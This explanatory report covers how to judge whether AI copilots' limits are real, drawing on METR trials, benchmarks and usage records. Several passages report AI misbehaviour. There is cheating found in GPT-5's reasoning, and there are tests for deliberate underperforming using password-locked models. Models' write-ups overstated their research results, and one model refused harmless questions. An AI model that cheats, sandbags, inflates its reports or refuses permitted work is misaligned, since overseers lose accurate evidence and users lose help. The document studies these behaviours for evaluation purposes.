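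Legal requirements for human review and the control reviewers actually exercise need separate forecasts, based on different evidence. Statutes, licences and published start dates are a good guide to whether a person will still have to sign off on AI outputs in 2030. Time per review, the share of outputs that reviewers change, and the share of planted errors they catch are better guides to how much control that person will have. Control could easily weaken without any change in the law, since a legislature may leave a rule alone for a decade while the number of decisions per reviewer doubles every year.

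Someone forecasting employment among claims reviewers mainly needs to predict whether the law will require human sign-off, because a company subject to that rule has to pay people to sign even if they don't read the claims. Someone forecasting accidents needs to predict how carefully people will review the AI's work. Where review has already become a formality, repealing the rule would eliminate the reviewers' jobs but barely change how many mistakes reach the public.

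## How to test whether a copilot's limits are real or assumed

Where the law leaves the choice open, firms usually keep a person in the loop because they believe the AI can't do the work alone. They may be right, but the belief may also come from an older model, a badly configured product or one hurried trial. A limit is real if it persists when the system gets a fair chance to work alone, and assumed if it disappears. An assumed limit can vanish as soon as somebody changes a setting, which is how a deployment overhang would close, but a real one usually lasts until developers build a better system.

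Some studies take the copilot role for granted. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that helped engineers at Amazon Web Services diagnose faults in a data service. D'Antonio and Xie told the engineers that the agent was a copilot and that people remained the decision-makers. That may have been the right arrangement, but the agent never resolved an incident alone, so the study can't show that the agent needed the engineers.

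### Five places where a limit can lie

A programmer might report that her copilot can suggest lines of code but could never fix a sales-tax bug on its own. Her report has at least five possible explanations, and each needs a different test.

| Source of the limit | What might be going wrong | Test that changes only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It can't work out how discounts, tax and refunds interact | Swap in another model and keep everything else |
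| Scaffold | It gives the model no way to search the code or run tests | Keep the model and add the missing tool |
| Permissions and defaults | The product stops for approval before every edit | Let the same system run without asking, in an isolated copy of the shop's code |
| User's skill | Her request doesn't mention that refunds must keep working | Give the same system a request written by an expert |
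| Evaluator's effort | She tried once, with the default settings | Repeat the trial with more attempts and a larger computing budget |

The framework of Xu and colleagues suggests also checking whether the agent's workspace lacks a file it needs and whether faulty verification is rejecting good work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested the effect of changing only the model. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to do the same job, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because the assignment was random, the Fable 5 group had no systematic advantage in skill. But people worked with the AI in both groups, so the comparison doesn't measure what either model can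 do alone.

Changing one factor at a time can also mislead, because some factors help only in combination. The invented success rates below are for an agent that fixes bugs.

| | Asks before every command | Runs without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Can't run tests | 20% | 21% |
| Can run tests | 24% | 65% |

Adding the test tool alone gains four points, and removing the approvals alone gains one. A team that tried each change separately would probably conclude that the model was the limit. Together the changes gain 45 points, because an agent that can run tests needs to run them dozens of times, and few users will approve that many runs. An evaluator would therefore do better to start with the most favourable combination of all five factors and, if the agent succeeds, remove the advantages one at a time to see which mattered.

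### Taking the person out

The most direct test takes a copilot that already works and removes the human. This provides the AI-alone arm that most copilot trials omit.

1. Collect finished jobs, such as 100 bugs that programmers tackled with the copilot, along with the original requests and files.
2. Restore each job in an isolated copy, where mistakes do no harm.
3. Run the same model and scaffold on each job, with a program approving every action.
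4. Have graders compare the results with the programmers' own, without knowing which are which.
5. Repeat the run with a written brief that contains the facts the programmer supplied along the way, but not her corrections.

The last step is needed because people give a copilot information as well as approval. If the programmers fixed 90 of the 100 bugs, the agent alone fixed 55, and the agent with the brief fixed 82, then missing information accounts for 27 of the 35 bugs separating the agent alone from the programmers. A better request could recover those 27, so only the other eight might be due to a real limit.

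It is hard to write a brief that states the requirements, such as "refunds must keep working," without giving away much of the solution, such as "the refund page has its own tax function." Testing on old jobs can also overstate the agent's ability if the fixes are public and the model saw them in training.

A parallel run avoids that problem by using new work. When a refund request reaches a shop's clerk, the agent gets it too, but the agent's decision goes into a log that nobody can see or act on. If the clerk and the agent agree on 940 of 1,000 requests, graders can concentrate on the other 60. They should also check a sample of the agreements, since both may have made the same mistake.

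D'Antonio and Xie's study came close to this design. Over 17 weeks, their agent posted an initial assessment of 232 incidents, typically within 36 seconds. For the 155 incidents in the second phase, another agent compared the assessment with what the engineers had done. But the engineers could read the assessment first, so some of the agreement may have come from engineers following the agent. D'Antonio and Xie also assumed that any mismatch revealed a gap in the written instructions, which excluded the model itself as a possible cause. Hiding the assessments until each incident was over would have made this a proper parallel run, though the engineers would have lost the agent's help.

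Parallel runs work best for single decisions. In a longer exchange, the customer replies to the clerk's message, not the agent's, so by the third message the agent is responding to a conversation it would have handled differently.

### Changing only the permissions

If an agent does well in isolation, the firm can test it on live work. The firm randomly assigns each job to one of three settings, in which the agent asks for approval before every action, only before risky ones, or never. The model, tools and staff stay the same. The firm then compares the quality of the finished work, the harm done and the human time spent.

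Random assignment matters because people who choose more autonomy differ from those who don't, which is why Claude Code's records can't show whether experience makes users more trusting. Some users will switch settings partway through a job, probably when it is going badly, so analysts should group jobs by the setting originally assigned. Otherwise the "never asks" setting would look better than it is, because users would have switched its failing jobs to other settings.

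A firm running such a trial needs about 680 jobs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 85%. Rare disasters are even harder to measure, since after 1,000 jobs without one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about three per 1,000. So this design suits work in which the firm can tolerate the worst mistake.

#### A natural comparison between Claude Code and chat

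Without a randomised trial, we can compare how people use the same kind of AI in different products. For example, in the June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic rated Claude Code 0.37 points higher for autonomy than chat and Cowork on its five-point scale.

About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kinds of output, and the other third because they produced different things. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output, and for scripts and code snippets the difference was 0.53 points. The clearest example is blog posts and articles, for which the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

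Part of the gap might come from better models, since Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model.

If that is right, much of the back-and-forth in chat is an assumed limit, because the model could have written the post from one prompt. But people choose which product to use, and that choice could produce the same numbers. Suppose some people always delegate, at autonomy level 4, and everyone else collaborates, at level 3, whichever product they use. If delegators make up 25% of chat users and 62% of Claude Code users, the averages are 3.25 and 3.62. That reproduces the full gap of 0.37 even though the product changes nobody's behaviour.

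The work may differ too, even when both tasks are classed as blog posts. Someone using Claude Code may be turning a folder of technical notes into a routine announcement, while someone in chat may be writing a personal essay. The ratings also measure how much people delegated, not whether they liked the result, so the posts written from one prompt may have been worse.

The comparison is decent evidence that a product's design affects autonomy, but poor evidence of how much. A better study would randomly offer some chat users Claude Code's way of working, then have graders compare the finished posts. Following people who use both products would also help, though they still choose which product to use for each job.

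### Raising the effort until results level off

Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to bring out what a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a careful version. METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, which prevents METR from tuning the agent to the tasks used for scoring. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens and rescores runs in which it cheated.

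To test a limit, an evaluator can repeat this procedure, doubling the effort each time. If the success rate goes from 20% to 34%, 41%, 42% and 42%, the limit is probably around 42% for that model and kind of scaffold. If it goes from 20% to 28%, 36% and 44%, it was still rising when the budget ran out, so the limit is still unknown.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the setup can affect a model's score. In this test, an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Someone who saw only the standard score would have thought the model still couldn't do nearly 30% of the test.

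MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) explains a similar jump by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When the harness kept the reasoning and condensed the old material, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. The 13.3% score might have made the model look unable to learn a new game, but much of the problem was that it no longer had a full record of what it had tried.

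An adapted setup can also overstate a model's ability if its designers build in their own understanding of the puzzles. Evaluators can check for this by trying the same setup on tasks its designers have never seen. The standard score is a better guide to what customers with an ordinary scaffold get today, but vendors can copy a setup that works, so the adapted score is a better guide to what customers will get next year.

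In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) changed the amount of reasoning and little else. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries, for 16 right answers in total.

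| Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and symbol manipulation | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Letting the model think for longer removed most of the apparent limit in maths but barely changed the one in vision. The vision limit may still be assumed rather than real, because Kelly and colleagues allowed no tools. The model might do better with a scaffold that let it enlarge part of the picture.

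#### Checking the method on a known skill

An evaluator also needs to know that the test would have detected the ability if the model had it. The simplest check is to run the same setup on a task of similar difficulty that the model has done before. If the model fails that too, the likely cause is a mundane fault, such as an expired password or a response cut off halfway. An easier task isn't enough, because a broken tool may matter only on harder tasks.

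A model might also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also revealed many instances of cheating. A stricter check is to train a copy of a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether the evaluator's usual methods can recover the skill without the password. If they can't, a failure found with those methods is weak evidence of a real limit.

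A test can also be too easy to show where a copilot's limits are. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It needed evidence from outside those tasks to judge that the model was unlikely to be able to automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably.

### Evidence of real limits

#### Long tasks at high success rates

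*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which at 50% success was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. The table applies GPT-5's curve to a model with a 27-hour horizon and compares it with the constant failure rate from the earlier cost model.

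| Required success rate | Longest task, with GPT-5's curve | Longest task, with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 4.9 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 95% | 44 minutes | 2 hours |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 23 minutes |

The bottom rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the same model could reasonably work alone for days on code with good tests but need a person working with it on a half-hour task where one error in a hundred is too many.

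A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks even when it averages 50%. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group. A firm that can recognise the first group in advance could automate those tasks fully, even though the average success rate looks poor.

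The 27-hour figure is also imprecise. When METR (2026) expanded its earlier task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

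Agents do worse on real work than these horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's researchers use agents. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Udinmwen also reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. An agent with a 27-hour horizon should complete 86% to 93% of three-hour tasks, depending on which column of the table applies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

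Part of that gap probably reflects a real limit on judgement. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while a research task may have no clear end point. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But internal research also depends on colleagues' unwritten knowledge. If the agents lacked that knowledge, a better brief would close some of the gap without any change in the model. Repeating the failed tasks with a full written brief would help separate the two explanations.

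#### Consistency on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the strict score, which requires 16 right answers, they averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Comparing two other scores shows which kind of failure a model has.

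| Model | At least one of four tries right | All four tries right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.6% | 52.6% |

Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were consistent, so asking again wouldn't help. Flash-Lite was often able to answer correctly but did so unreliably, and taking the most common of several answers could fix some of its errors. Consistent failures are better evidence of a real limit. About 73% of the wrong answers across all models were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. An agent that has to read charts or inspect photographs may therefore need a person, or another kind of check, even if it writes excellent code.

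Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had failed, so these results shouldn't be read as the failure rate on ordinary easy work. The results also don't show that people are more consistent, because nobody gave people the repeated version of the test. Human testers had one try at each original question and got 90.8% right. If their errors were independent, they would give 16 right answers in a row only about 21% of the time.

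Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of tries. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. That part of its limit comes from safety settings that the vendor could change, not from a lack of ability.

#### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a technique for training AI that matched one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results, so a manager who read only the write-ups would have been misled.

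This is strong evidence that those models couldn't be relied on to carry out that kind of research alone. The agents had time, money and a clear measure of success, so a lack of these can't explain their failure. The result is weaker evidence that people could have done better under the same conditions, because the comparison is with a single human success, chosen after the fact, and most human research ideas also fail. A fair baseline would give several researchers who didn't know the technique the same goal and budget.

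Two newer models had been trained on text that described the technique. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Their results also show how quickly a test stops measuring invention, because newer models can learn the answer in training.

### What a run of failures can prove

An agent that fails 20 times out of 20 looks hopeless, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. If the true success rate is s, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − s)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

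s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 failures, that comes to about 14%.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to a task that an agent fails in all six of METR's runs. METR can measure an agent's average performance over more than a hundred tasks much more reliably than its performance on any one of them.

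Whether a 14% success rate is negligible depends on how hard it is to check the answers. If a program can check them, the agent needs about seven attempts on average to succeed, and 20 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time, so it could work alone on problems it usually fails. If a person must spend an hour reviewing each attempt, the same agent is useless. So 20 failures don't rule out autonomy for code with thorough tests, but they nearly do for legal advice.

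The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Twenty attempts at one bug are mainly evidence about that bug. If each task is tried m times, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of ρ, then n total attempts are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five bugs tried four times each, with a correlation of 0.5, count as only eight independent attempts, which raises the bound from 14% to 31%. Trying twenty different bugs once each would be a better use of the same twenty attempts.

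The same arithmetic applies to successes. Twenty perfect runs are compatible with a failure rate of 14%, and a firm that needs 99% reliability would have to see 299 consecutive successes. Vendors' demonstrations rarely include anywhere near that many runs.

### A rule for calling a limit real

We can call a limit real, for a named system, kind of task and required success rate, when four conditions hold.

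1. The agent had the tools, permissions and written information that the job requires, and skilled people succeed under the same conditions.
2. The same setup worked on a comparable task that the model can do.
3. The last two doublings of effort raised the success rate by less than a margin that the evaluator fixed in advance.
4. The agent failed often enough, on enough different tasks, that the highest plausible success rate is below the one required.

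A limit is untested if any of these conditions isn't met. It counts as assumed only once someone has shown the system working alone at the required success rate.

Even the best published evidence doesn't fully meet this strict rule. The vision failures in *Humanity's First Exam* don't meet the first condition because the models had no tools. Epoch AI's test falls short because no people attempted the task under the same conditions as the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's original 13.3% on the ARC puzzles would have failed the third condition, since a better harness nearly tripled the score. A forecaster can still use such evidence, but should allow for the possibility that the limit will disappear without a new model.

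Even a limit that passes the test needs an estimated end date. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons, the lengths of the longest tasks that models can do at a given success rate, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If h is a model's time horizon today at the success rate a firm requires, and L is the length of the task the firm wants done, the limit should last about 3.6 × log₂(L/h) months. In the earlier table, h is between 1.8 and 4.1 hours at 90% success.

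| Length of task | How long the limit should last |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.5 to 8 months |
| 40 hours | 12 to 16 months |
| 160 hours | 19 to 23 months |

If the horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, each of these dates would shift by about four months. The dates also assume that the trend continues and that, as METR expects, horizons at 90% success grow as fast as those at 50%. They apply to well-defined software tasks. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's data would predict, so limits on messier work should last longer.

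Where no such trend exists, it's sensible to repeat the test at every major model release. Claude Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 30.5% on the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, and Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. A conclusion about vision based on the first model would have been badly out of date one version later. Each repeat needs new tasks, because the answers to the old ones may be in the newer model's training data.

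A better model won't by itself remove limits that lie outside it, such as a file that nobody gives it or a rule that requires a doctor's signature. METR's trend implies that horizons will be about 12 times as long as today's by the end of 2027, 13 months away. If a copilot fails day-long software tasks in a test because the model isn't capable enough, that result should therefore carry little weight in a forecast for that date. A failure caused by missing records or permissions could still occur then, unless the firm fixes them.

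## How researchers' and developers' expectations bias the forecast

Expectations can bias a forecast in two ways. Forecasters may misread good data because of their own interests or experience, or they may correctly read data that already reflect the beliefs of the people who designed the product. Tests can have a similar problem, because people who test a copilot's limits tend to choose the tasks, the setup and when to stop trying according to what they already believe. Asking more forecasters can reduce misreading if their biases differ, but it can't correct bias in the usage records they all rely on.

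### What makes forecasters lean one way

Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called AI agents "the new digital workforce" in January 2025 and predicted a multitrillion-dollar industry. Agents usually need more computing than chat does, so Nvidia would profit if he were right. Advisory firms have a less obvious interest. Forrester, which sells research and advice to companies, expects custom-built agents to start slowly and eventually overtake ready-made ones. It ends its forecast by offering clients a session on the changing market, which they are more likely to book if they expect upheaval.

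Vendors can also have a commercial interest in favouring copilots, because liability and the EU's rules on high-risk AI give them a reason to insist that a person makes the decisions. When someone has a stake in a claim, that is a good reason to check it, but the claim may still be true.

Many forecasters also base their forecasts on software development, because they write code themselves and agents were first widely used in programming. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes how the success of Claude Code and Codex made it seem natural that agents would soon handle other kinds of work.

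Usage records and research papers encourage the same assumption. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude chat usage around the start of 2025. The three most common tasks in research papers on agents were all in computing. A researcher who consults her own experience, her colleagues' papers and a vendor's records may think she has three independent sources, but all three are mostly about software.

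People who have published a forecast have another reason to score it kindly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025 and shared a graph of how fast coding time horizons at 80% success would grow. The graph contained an error. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that real progress was 66% as fast as on that graph, but 104% as fast as in a central run of the model the group had meant to plot. Reporting only the second figure would have made a clear miss look like a nearly perfect prediction, without the group saying anything false.

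### How a belief gets into the usage records

Suppose the head of a product team believes AI can only be a copilot. She makes the product require approval before every action. Her team trains the model to stop and check whenever a request is ambiguous. They test it only on single answers, such as whether it suggests the right next line of code, so they never find out whether it could fix a whole bug. A year later, they have records of millions of sessions in which people approved each action and answered the model's questions. An analyst who reads those records accurately will conclude that people use AI as a copilot, and the team will cite that conclusion when it designs the next version.

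A default can have a large effect by itself. Suppose a share d of users never change the default, and a share c of the rest choose to approve each action. The share who approve each action is then d + (1 − d)c if the product asks for approval by default, and (1 − d)c if it doesn't. With d at 70% and c at 40%, the apparent share of copilot users in the same group would be 82% under the first default and 12% under the second.

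Anthropic's records could be misleading in either direction because Claude Code's default changed in August 2026. Giving randomly chosen users a different default would show how much of the pattern comes from users' own choices.

Designers who expect autonomy can produce the opposite bias. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use two agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each did two tasks, such as planning a holiday and making slides. They generally managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and liked the products.

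However, the agents tended to act as though users wanted little involvement, when many wanted more. One participant asked for a pause button. Another complained that an agent planning a trip hadn't asked whether to look for one bed or two. Several thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for a small change. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, and some didn't notice.

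The user in such a session may have wanted to intervene and not known how. A record of the session might contain one instruction followed by dozens of actions, which could be mistaken for confident delegation. These users were newcomers working with products from 2025, and practice would probably remove some of the difficulties. But the study is a good reason not to treat a lack of interruptions as a sign that people want autonomy.

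### Copilots renamed as agents

Counts of agents can also rise because vendors rename what they already sell. Suppose that ten of the 200 business applications in a market contain an autonomous agent and 60 contain a copilot. If vendors rename half the copilots "agents" without changing the software, the number of "agents" rises from ten to 40, and the share of applications labeled as having one rises from 5% to 20%.

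The advisory firm Gartner (2025) calls this "agent washing". In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents really did, though it didn't explain in its announcement how it decided which ones counted. Other analysts, such as Forrester, use "agent" more loosely, to include products that help workers summarise emails, draft text and find information, which is copilot work by the definitions used here.

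Weber found, though, that vendors' switch from "copilot" to "agent" coincided with a real change in their systems, from single steps to plans of several steps, so not every renamed product should be dismissed. But Weber's examples can't show what share of the renamed products changed.

Both errors can affect the same forecast. Counting product names overstates how common agents are, and relying on usage records from a product that always asks for approval understates how much people would delegate. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

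### METR's developer trial

A trial from early 2025 shows how wrong people can be about AI's effect on their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for METR and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task took about two hours on average.

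Before each task, the programmers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old. They reported their own times and usually recorded their screens. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them more for better predictions.

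| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The programmers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down, and weeks of experience barely changed their minds.

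Screen recordings suggest some reasons. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and review it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, though the researchers found the evidence for this unclear.

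The measured slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. Even for the tools tested, the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and the programmers knew their large, mature projects so well that AI was less useful to them. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the result. The gap between what people believed and what the trial measured is more useful to a forecaster. The trial didn't test AI working alone, but if people can't tell whether a copilot is speeding them up, their opinion on whether an agent would be better deserves little weight.

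#### The follow-up

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

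METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Participants who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

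Withholding tasks from an experiment can make the time saved by AI look smaller than it is. Suppose a programmer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20 hours, or 20%. If she withholds half of the 40 tasks because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the experiment covers 80 tasks and the measured saving is ten hours, or 12.5%. The estimate falls further if the programmers who benefit most from AI don't take part at all.

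In this case, the participants' expectations changed the data. Their refusals to work without AI don't prove that it had become very useful, because the first trial shows that people can like a tool that slows them down. METR's later comparison of Claude Fable 5 with an older model avoided the problem by giving everyone the same task and an AI to do it with.

#### Asking people instead

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Both could be true, because someone might use AI to build, in an hour, a data dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week but hardly matters to the project.

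Respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. METR's trial found a slowdown at about that time, though with different people and a different measure. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

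METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and had corrected for it, but also considers that they may have given too much weight to their employer's famous result. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Using records instead of opinions doesn't fully solve the problem. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x. This method replaces the user's impression with a model's guess about work that nobody did by hand.

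### Gaps between users, workers and experts

Anthropic asked Claude users in 2026 how much of their work AI could do, and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions. People who more often handed over whole tasks thought AI could already do more of their work, and expected it to do more within a year. They were also more optimistic about their pay and job security.

Heavy delegators may have learned what AI can do by letting it try, in which case forecasters should listen to them. But their answers add little if they delegate because they already believed AI was capable. Following the same people over time would help show whether their expectations rise before or after they start delegating.

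The respondents aren't typical workers. About 30% were in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employment. Anthropic also left out people with fewer than five sessions. Women made up 12% of the sample, and their share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after accounting for occupation. If people in computing thought AI could do 60% of their tasks and everyone else said 30%, the survey's average would be 39%, but the average for the US workforce would be about 31%.

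Software engineers and construction managers gave very different estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could already do, but they expected roughly the same increase over the next year. This result suggests that people disagree more about what AI can do now than about how fast it will improve. Disagreements about current abilities are easier to resolve because tests can help settle them.

Shao and colleagues found a different gap in WORKBank, their database of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers and 52 AI experts rated each task on a scale from 1, where AI handles it alone, to 5, where AI can't function without continuous human involvement. The ratings matched on only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks and less on about a quarter.

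The survey by Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". Shao and colleagues describe the answers as the level of involvement workers want, but the workers may have disagreed with the experts about how much the tasks need. The two groups could disagree because a credit analyst, for example, knows which parts of her job never appear in a task description, while an AI researcher knows more about the tools. When asked directly what they wanted, workers were positive about full automation for 46.1% of tasks.

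The experts' ratings aren't a firm standard either, because the experts agreed with one another only moderately and were judging the systems of early 2025. Some workers may have asked for more human involvement because they feared for their jobs. The database is therefore more useful for predicting where workers will resist agents than what agents can do. That resistance matters mainly where workers have some say over how their employer uses AI.

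### Scoring dated predictions

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post on 6 January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*. Newport reports that OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, expected ChatGPT to start doing tasks such as filling in paperwork and booking hotels.

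Newport concluded a year later that none of this had happened, citing a case in which ChatGPT's agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu. His conclusion is fair for office work and personal errands but too harsh for programming, where Claude Code had reached annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. Altman's prediction is also almost impossible to prove wrong because he said "may."

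Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific prediction in early 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of dated forecasts with verdicts, marks this as false "in the relevant sense" by September 2025, because counting lines of code is a poor measure. Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant or how to count it, so the verdict depends partly on choices the scorer made afterwards.

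Analysts' figures are often harder to check than they look. In June 2025, Gartner predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. In August, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. Either Gartner's view changed drastically in two months or the announcements count different things. In one place in the August announcement, Gartner also wrote "up to" 40%, which any lower figure would satisfy. The deadline is less than a month away, but Gartner didn't name a source for checking the prediction.

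Sceptics have a mixed record too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted in 2025 that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks drawn up for his bet with Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as correct, and later progress doesn't change that because Marcus gave a number and a date.

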